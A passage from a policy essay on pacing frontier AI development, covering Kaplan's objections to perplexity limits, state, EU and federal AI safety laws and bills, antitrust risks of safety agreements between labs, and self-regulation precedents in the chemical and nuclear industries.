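Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the question, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

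The first and third objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at finding software flaws while its prediction of ordinary text hardly improves or even gets worse. A lab close to the limit would therefore focus on reinforcement learning, and its models could become more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same. A lab could also easily game the test by first making its model slightly less confident in every prediction, which would raise the perplexity without making the model less useful.

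These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker objections to using it alongside tests of hacking, biology and AI research. Under that combined approach, a lab that crossed any one of the limits would have to show safeguards. This would be harder to game, though it would bring back arguments about which tests to use. The labs would also have to agree on what counts as "adequate" safeguards, which perplexity can't help them decide.

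Kaplan's post casts doubt on another popular measure, the amount of computing used in training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, yet some of these were more capable than any earlier model. In recent years, better methods had improved models more than extra computing had. This matters for the law because the rules in California and Europe both use the amount of computing to decide which models they cover.

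### Too weak, or too convenient for the leaders

Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they go far enough. It thinks nobody will know how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. It also thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The disagreement depends largely on how long safety research needs, and nobody has good evidence about that.

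Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which good practice at one lab spreads to the rest. Amodei gives hiring as an example. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become interested in it. Mowshowitz likes the method but suspects that some recruits name the practice just to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic's own standard is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a minimum standard copied from Anthropic would be too low even if every lab adopted it and compliance was verified.

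Other critics worry that the leading labs would write the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race he proposes to slow. Amodei's first essay gives some support to this worry. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and keeping that advantage is most valuable to labs that are already ahead.

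Smaller labs have a related complaint about access. In August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about its rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting framework stayed private and that smaller labs resented this. Companies that aren't allowed to read the framework can't easily comply with it.

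Audit costs also burden small companies more than large ones. An audit that costs 5 million dollars takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns 10 billion, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns 50 million. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. But a small company can have a dangerous model, especially if it copied a larger rival's, so this exemption might leave out the developer whose policy sets the effective standard. Exempting less capable models instead would avoid this problem and still spare most small developers the cost.

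The charge of self-protection doesn't fit all of Amodei's proposals. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and says that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from liability. Those terms would leave Anthropic open to stricter state laws and to lawsuits. A company that wanted shelter from regulation would normally ask for one lenient federal law that overrode the states and limited lawsuits. A standard that helps the leading companies can also protect the public, so the motive for proposing it is a poor guide to whether it would work.

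### What the law requires

A law can impose consequences that voluntary agreements lack, and it can bind companies that would never sign one. To raise the minimum, it must also specify how good the safeguards must be. The three federal bills in the table are proposals. Their details come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy.

| Law or bill | Main duty | Does it set a level of safeguards? |
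| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks | Partly, since the company proposes the level and the European Commission can challenge it |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Undergo federal evaluation | No binding standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
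| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Get approval before release | In effect yes, through the approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators | In effect yes, since the government could block models and limit how fast abilities grow |

The EU's AI Act goes further than any other law in force. It requires companies with the most capable general models to reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains one way to do this. A company that signs it divides each risk into tiers, states which tier it considers acceptable and releases a model only if the risk stays within that tier. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks. Two companies can still accept different levels of risk, but neither can comply just by publishing a weak policy. Since August 2026 the Commission has been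 able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the state about serious incidents. A company whose framework promised very little could comply fully. But the law can strengthen voluntary commitments if a company includes them in its framework. For example, if a company included its promises under the White House accord, California could fine it for breaking them. The risk of fines also gives companies a reason to leave such promises out.

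In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have set a minimum safety standard by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, the governor agreed with the legislature on changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. New York will require reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

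California's definition of a frontier model also starts at 10²⁶ operations, more than it took to train most of the 2026 Claude models. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one larger model, but the duty to report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to the smaller ones. A developer that reached dangerous abilities through efficient methods or distillation might never reach the threshold. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also apply the same rules to a model below it.

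The federal bills would avoid some of these problems because a regulator could judge the model itself. All three would put that regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. An understaffed regulator would delay releases under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval first, but would let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act, which would allow a model to go on sale unless someone stopped it. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in ways nobody intended, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the current lag, open-weight models could match today's closed ones in a third to half of that time.

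### Foreign developers of open-weight models

Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are the hardest to cover with shared standards, and they also matter most for the misuse argument in cybersecurity.

The EU's rules formally apply to them. The AI Act covers anyone who offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is, and its exemption for open-source models doesn't extend to those with systemic risk. California's law doesn't exempt foreign companies either, although its stricter duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. Alibaba's revenue is well above that, but a start-up with an equally capable model may fall below it. New York's law has similar limits.

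These rules would be difficult to enforce against some foreign developers. A fine would hurt Alibaba, which has offices, customers and money in Europe, but a Beijing company that sells little abroad could ignore it and leave its model online. A regulator could order websites in its own territory to stop offering the weights, which would deter casual users and respectable businesses. But it couldn't recall copies already downloaded, and an organised group would get the file from somewhere else. The three federal bills would run into the same problem even if Congress wrote them to cover every developer in the world, because requiring approval before release works only on a company that has something to lose by releasing without it.

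That leaves agreements with the governments that can regulate these companies at home, and measures that delay their models. Amodei's third step is to seek such agreements. The United States and China have made a small start by planning a hotline to report AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident but doesn't set a minimum standard for anyone. Amodei also supports three American bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. If they worked, Chinese labs would take longer to match each new closed model, so the strict labs' policies would protect the public for longer. The bills wouldn't improve the safeguards on the Chinese models.

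## Antitrust limits on agreements about safety

When labs agree on a safety standard, they are competitors making a deal, which antitrust law exists largely to prevent. A joint promise to hold back a dangerous model would keep a product off the market, just as a deal between oil companies to pump less oil would. The White House accord, the planned Standards Authority and Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development all raise the question of which promises labs can lawfully make to each other.

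### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, makes illegal "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI paused training in August, each on its own, so neither decision broke Section 1, regardless of any harm to their customers. The same conduct could have been illegal if the two companies had promised it to each other.

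It can be hard to distinguish acting alone from making an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, gives the example of OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it could hardly assist a rival that hadn't agreed, and the charter mentions working out "case-by-case agreements".

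Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices or divide up customers and, ordinarily, agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

An English case from 1711 shows what kind of benefit counts. A man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court upheld the promise. Customers temporarily had one fewer baker to choose from, but nobody would pay much for a bakery if the seller could open another next door, and people have more reason to build up a business if they can sell it.

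Losing an antitrust case is expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose four labs with 40 million paying subscribers between them agree to a three-month delay, which makes each subscription worth a dollar less per month during that time. The damages would be 120 million dollars, or 360 million after tripling, and a court could make any one of the four pay all of it. Google could afford that, but a start-up in the same agreement might not survive.

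### Why safety is a weak defence

A lab may not be able to defend a safety agreement under the rule of reason by arguing that the agreement prevents disasters. A professional body made a similar argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) and lost.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The government sued in 1972. The society replied that price competition would push engineers towards cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The trial court struck down the rule without examining whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The Supreme Court called the defence that competition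 is itself dangerous "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It refused to make an exception for engineers, even though public safety depends on their work.

The argument for slowing AI development is similar. Labs would say that competition leads to hasty releases and that hasty releases endanger people. Even with excellent evidence for both claims, a court might decide that the claims were irrelevant.

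A defence is more likely to succeed if it argues that the agreement promotes competition. The court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes do this, and it left the society free to seek a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Labs that agreed to run the same jailbreak test and publish the results could argue that this lets customers compare models on safety, which they can't easily do now. Labs that agreed to withhold models couldn't make this argument, because their agreement would give customers fewer models to choose from.

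Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. But people who drive across a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, so the distinction depends mainly on the size of the disaster. A court might find this distinction persuasive, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

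### The carmakers and smog

Courts also have historical reasons to distrust competitors who cooperate in the name of safety. The US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time reported that month that the suit accused them of using this cooperation to hinder and delay the devices from as early as 1953.

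In 1955 the companies had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. Sharing spreads a good invention quickly, but it also gives each company less reason to invent a better device, because a company that pays to develop one gains no lead over its rivals. The government also charged the companies with conspiring to eliminate competition in installing the devices. If no carmaker installs a device before the others, none has to explain why its cars are dirtier than a rival's, and regulators can't point to a car as proof that the device works.

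The case never went to trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The two sides then negotiated a consent decree, a settlement made binding by court order, which the court approved in October 1969. Several states, counties and cities objected because they wanted an admission of liability that would help them claim triple damages, but the carmakers refused to make one. In a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. There is good reason to suspect that the carmakers' cooperation kept the air dirtier for longer, but nobody proved it in court.

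The decree barred the automakers from exchanging confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a joint position to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later allowed lawful joint research but kept the ban on agreements "to delay installation of Devices".

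AI labs could easily make a similar agreement with good intentions. Suppose six labs agree to introduce stronger biology filters together in June, so that none loses scientists who use its model to a laxer rival. A lab whose filter is ready in January would leave its model less protected for five months, and the slowest lab would have set the standard for all six. An agreed minimum that lets any lab be stricter or move sooner would avoid this.

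### Six agreements ranked by legal risk

No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI labs, so the ranking below applies general antitrust principles to six possible ones.

| Agreement | Main legal concern | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing threat data | Labs might also exchange commercial secrets | Low |
| Joint testing | Labs learn about each other's unreleased models | Low to moderate |
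| A common capability threshold | It might trigger a joint delay | Low to moderate |
| A common filter standard | It changes the product and may exclude small labs | Moderate |
| A rule against lax rivals | It may be a group boycott | High |
| An agreed delay | It limits output | Highest |

Threat data might include the network addresses of accounts trying to distil a model. Labs that share these addresses still compete for every customer. But according to Just Security, Meserole testified in June that members of the Frontier Model Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

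OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful because a lab could fix any problems they revealed before release. But they would also show each lab how far along its rival was, and a lab that knows its rival is months behind has less reason to hurry. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and it lets labs that notify the government limit any damages to the actual loss. The law doesn't cover agreements that restrict output.

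Labs could adopt a common threshold for "significant" uplift, much as manufacturers agree on a unit of measurement. The antitrust risk stays low if each lab decides for itself what to do when a model crosses the threshold. The risk is higher if every lab must stop at that point, because the labs have then agreed to a delay.

If labs agree on a common filter standard, such as a promise that their models will withstand every attack on FAR.AI's list, the agreement affects what customers can buy. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if any company could take part and members remained free to exceed the standard. A small developer might still object that the largest labs had chosen requirements only they could afford, and it would have a stronger case if there was little technical evidence for those requirements.

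A rule against lax rivals goes further, because members punish companies that don't meet the standard, for example by refusing to rent them computing power. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a heater maker's complaint that an industry association had denied its gas burner a safety seal and that gas companies would not supply homes that used it. The court held that the complaint described an illegal boycott. The planned Standards Authority could face the same problem if Google, which also rents out computing power, refused to serve developers that hadn't joined.

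If labs promised one another to follow Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, that would be an agreed delay. So would a joint decision to keep a model from the public while defenders prepare. In an example from Just Security, several labs might want to show the government their models 90 days before release instead of 30, but each might worry about falling behind if it did so alone. A promise to wait together would solve that problem but could also count as a limit on output.

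The agreements with the least antitrust risk do little about the weakest policy. A lax lab can share threat data with other labs without strengthening its own filters, while a rule against lax rivals would put direct pressure on it.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for an agreed delay comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Felstead sets out how it would work:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
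2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends mostly on what makes the other developers stop. Felstead discusses three private arrangements for getting them to stop, and adds that Congress could instead require it.

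| Version | What makes labs stop | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Public pressure and each lab's own judgement | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each lab's separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate |
| Formal agreement | Promises the labs make to one another | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Statute | A legal duty | Little or none |

In the voluntary version, lab B reads that lab A's model has failed and decides, without any agreement between the labs, whether to stop work on its own similar model. But lab B has no assurance that lab C will stop too, so it may well carry on.

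The shared auditor is meant to provide that assurance without a direct promise between labs. Each lab signs only with the auditor, which runs the tests and tells everyone when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend but points out that one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output. Separate contracts also give the labs only limited protection. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a conspiracy among five book publishers to raise the price of e-books, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

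METR's staff now work inside Anthropic and will also assess OpenAI's models. This raises little antitrust concern as long as METR only reports its findings. If METR began telling OpenAI that Anthropic had stopped training, so that OpenAI could stop too, the arrangement would start to resemble the shared auditor.

A formal agreement would be the most effective private way to set a shared minimum, but also the easiest to attack in court, because, as Felstead explains, the features that make a pause work also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A shared minimum needs a common measure, a way to verify compliance, a penalty and wide coverage. A plaintiff's lawyer could use the written measure as the text of the agreement, the inspection reports as evidence that the labs were checking up on one another, and the penalty as evidence that the promise was binding. If the agreement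 covers every frontier lab, customers can't escape it by going to a competitor, so the harm to competition is greater.

Antitrust law is therefore least of an obstacle in an assurance game, where each lab is willing to be strict if it expects the others to be, and audits alone may give it enough confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, labs need a binding agreement with a penalty, which is the kind of agreement Section 1 of the Sherman Act targets.

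Labs can't avoid antitrust risk just by making their promises conditional. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is a statement of its own policy, but if a rival published a matching one and both then paused, a court might infer that the two statements were an offer and an acceptance.

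A statute would largely remove the difficulty, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone.

### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, labs could read how the government judged such arrangements in guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them, saying that they relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. As chair, he has since said that it "left millions of businesses in the dark", in the FTC notice that opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines.

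The agencies accepted comments until 24 April 2026. They asked about joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing, but not AI safety. The research organisation RAND and several other groups nevertheless asked for guidance on AI safety in their comments. The agencies were still working on new guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had issued none on AI security by August, when Just Security reviewed the question. No replacement guidelines were publicly known in early December.

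### The July bill

On 23 July 2026, two U.S. senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would give companies an antitrust exemption to share information and assistance about certain AI risks, and to agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

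The bill lists six risks:

- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, where this seriously threatens national security,
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons,
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system,
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these, and
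- weak security that exposes a model to such misuse or to those four countries.

This list would cover a shared biology filter, because the filter limits the use of AI in order to reduce the risk of biological weapons, but it would not cover a joint rule against humiliating pictures like those people made with Grok.

Several conditions are meant to prevent abuse. Before an agreed delay begins, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and that at most an insubstantial part of the action served other purposes. Anyone who receives shared information must have internal controls that limit its use for other purposes. Even if the companies prove all this, a court can stop them if the Attorney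 General shows that their agreement would probably increase the listed risks overall. That might happen if a long American pause let a Chinese lab take the lead.

The purpose test could be hard to pass. If two labs delayed their models because of a biological risk, but an email showed that one of them also wanted time to catch up with a third lab, the exemption might fail. A plaintiff could also cite Amodei's remark that developers need not lose their commercial advantage by pacing.

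The bill is otherwise permissive. Companies have to notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay, and it keeps the notice secret. Labs could therefore agree to hold back a model without the public learning of the agreement. By contrast, Felstead had proposed in March to allow restrictions on output through a process that was transparent, time-limited and open to review.

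The bill's text also differs slightly from its sponsors' description. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. In the bill, that list applies explicitly only to the sharing of information and assistance. The purpose test is the main barrier to abuse of an agreed delay.

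Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Under that version, a finding by the Justice Department or the FTC that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition would have been enough to end their protection. The July bill leaves more to the courts, which reduces the agencies' control and gives labs more certainty.

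The bill has made little visible progress. PRIA's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists the Senate version as introduced, the first step in the process. Supporters also tried to use the annual defence bill, to which sponsors often try to attach unrelated measures because it passes every year. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and no exemption for AI labs had become law.

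### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Amodei's essay of 12 September turned a specialist question into a public dispute. He wrote that the government should mediate safety talks between labs "or at least enable" them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed support the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

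Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the exchange of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption.

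The plaintiffs will need more than the public exchange. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required such complaints to contain facts that suggest a real agreement, because competitors often act alike independently. Four executives' praise for the same essay does not clearly show that they agreed to anything. The plaintiffs will also find it hard to show that subscribers had already lost something within six days. But the talks about a Standards Authority, which began before the essay, may give them better evidence if the case gets far enough for them to demand internal documents. No ruling was publicly known in early December.

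The case may affect the labs even if it fails, because their lawyers can now cite an actual lawsuit over talks about slowing down. Before September, they could only warn that someone might sue.

The companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for what Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes as a broad exemption from antitrust law. The administration's term "moat-digging" refers to building an advantage that keeps competitors out. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and for protection from antitrust law at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history coordinate under an exemption.

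The accord of 29 September is fairly safe from antitrust challenge because none of its commitments requires anyone to hold back a product. The White House brokered it, but government encouragement doesn't make an agreement lawful, as the carmakers' experience shows.

### Does legal fear block useful work?

The fullest case that antitrust law slows safety cooperation between labs appears in Just Security. Researchers who find a weakness that affects several labs' models need to warn their counterparts within hours or days, but a company's lawyers may take far longer to approve the call. A company can ask the Justice Department for a "business review" of a proposed project or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but either often takes months. The joint research law is designed for formal projects with contracts, not for hurried exchanges between two security teams.

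Cybersecurity offers a precedent for fixing this. Companies once hesitated to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers advised against it. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of such information. Some companies still worried, since private plaintiffs and state officials can sue even if federal agencies see no violation, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. The exemption may hardly have changed what was legal, but it made the rules much clearer.

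The Just Security article comes from people who helped develop the idea behind the July bill and advised its sponsors, so it is not a neutral source. Its best evidence is Meserole's testimony that the forum's members had never discussed how to counter distillation. All of them lose money when a rival copies their models, so something other than self-interest must have kept them from discussing it. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of safety work, because a lab that would rather not show a rival its unreleased model can claim that its lawyers won't allow it.

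Some critics of an antitrust exemption distrust the request for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Others think an exemption is unnecessary. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

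Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, also opposed an exemption. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but that guidance would help, including prompt replies to companies that ask for a review. One expert said industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against competition at all, and cited the engineers' case.

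Both sides have a point, but about different agreements. The law is already fairly favourable to sharing threat data and testing jointly, and if the agencies said so clearly and answered labs' questions within days, that would probably remove most of labs' fear of antitrust liability. Guidance would protect labs less if they agreed to a delay, because it can't stop subscribers from suing or oblige a judge to accept a defence that the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. Only an act of Congress could give a lab legal certainty before it joins a pause.

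An exemption would only permit agreements, however, and the laxest lab could still refuse to sign one.

### The European Union

American labs that sell in Europe must also comply with EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But the article allows an agreement that contributes to technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains.

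This leaves more room for a shared minimum than the engineers' case does. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted both the environmental benefit and the savings on electricity bills. Labs that agreed to stop offering models without biology filters could make a similar argument, although the risk of an attack is much harder to measure than a washing machine's electricity use.

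European regulators brought a similar case to the smog case in 2021, when the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros over an agreement on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it reported the others. The companies' systems met the legal limits. Their offence was agreeing not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do it. Labs would run the same risk if they agreed on a minimum safety standard and treated it as the most any of them would do.

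## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities, DNA suppliers and stockbrokers have all tried to police themselves, in some cases for decades. In each case, it helps to ask whether one firm's failure hurt the others, whether members could see what the others were doing, whether anyone could punish a member that fell short, and who stayed outside.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care after Bhopal

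In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. After that, an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others more. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by an average of about 0.3% within five days. In the five years after Bhopal, the average drop was about 1.1%.

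The American industry responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member of its main trade association had to adopt. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but it could do that by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

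King and Lenox tested whether members polluted less, using the emissions that 3,606 American plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

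Members started out dirtier than similar firms and improved more slowly. After 1990, the annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the total alone might have made the programme look like a success.

The result isn't conclusive, because members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison is weak because few firms joined or left during those years.

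Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so members lost roughly four years of progress. Because firms choose whether to join, they used pressures on a firm's other plants to help separate the programme's effect from firms' reasons for joining. For example, if local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less. When Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although New Jersey's rules don't apply there. A change in pollution at the Louisiana plant is therefore more likely to come from the programme itself.

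The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that would save $180 million a year.

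Self-interest may explain why members did better on accidents than on pollution. In Barnett and King's data, an average accident cost a company about 1.4% of its market value, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. Legal emissions cost a company much less.

Many critics blamed the programme's failings on the lack of outside checks. Members began to review one another in 1996, but these reviews were not audits (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). In 1998 a campaign group asked members' plants for information that the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it. From 2005 the association made every member obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

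Outside certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data on 821 chemical plants to compare members with non-members before and after certification was introduced, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small benefit.

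A likely reason is that the auditors certify a company's procedures for handling safety and pollution, while the company sets its own targets. Outside audits of an AI lab would have the same limitation if the lab set itself a weak standard. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), published by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell how much the programme contributed to that cut.

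Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. Once it began, the harm an average accident did to other firms' share prices became negligible. Barnett and King credit members for opening their plants to visitors and sharing information after accidents. But members got no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did. A chemical company could therefore stay out, avoid the cost and still benefit from the industry's improved reputation.

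### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO transformed safety in the industry. The title echoes INPO's founding chairman, who said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at one plant would affect them all.

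Reactor owners depend on one another financially through insurance. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor have to help pay, up to roughly 160 million dollars per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, describes the plants as one another's insurers and argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a badly run plant pays more.

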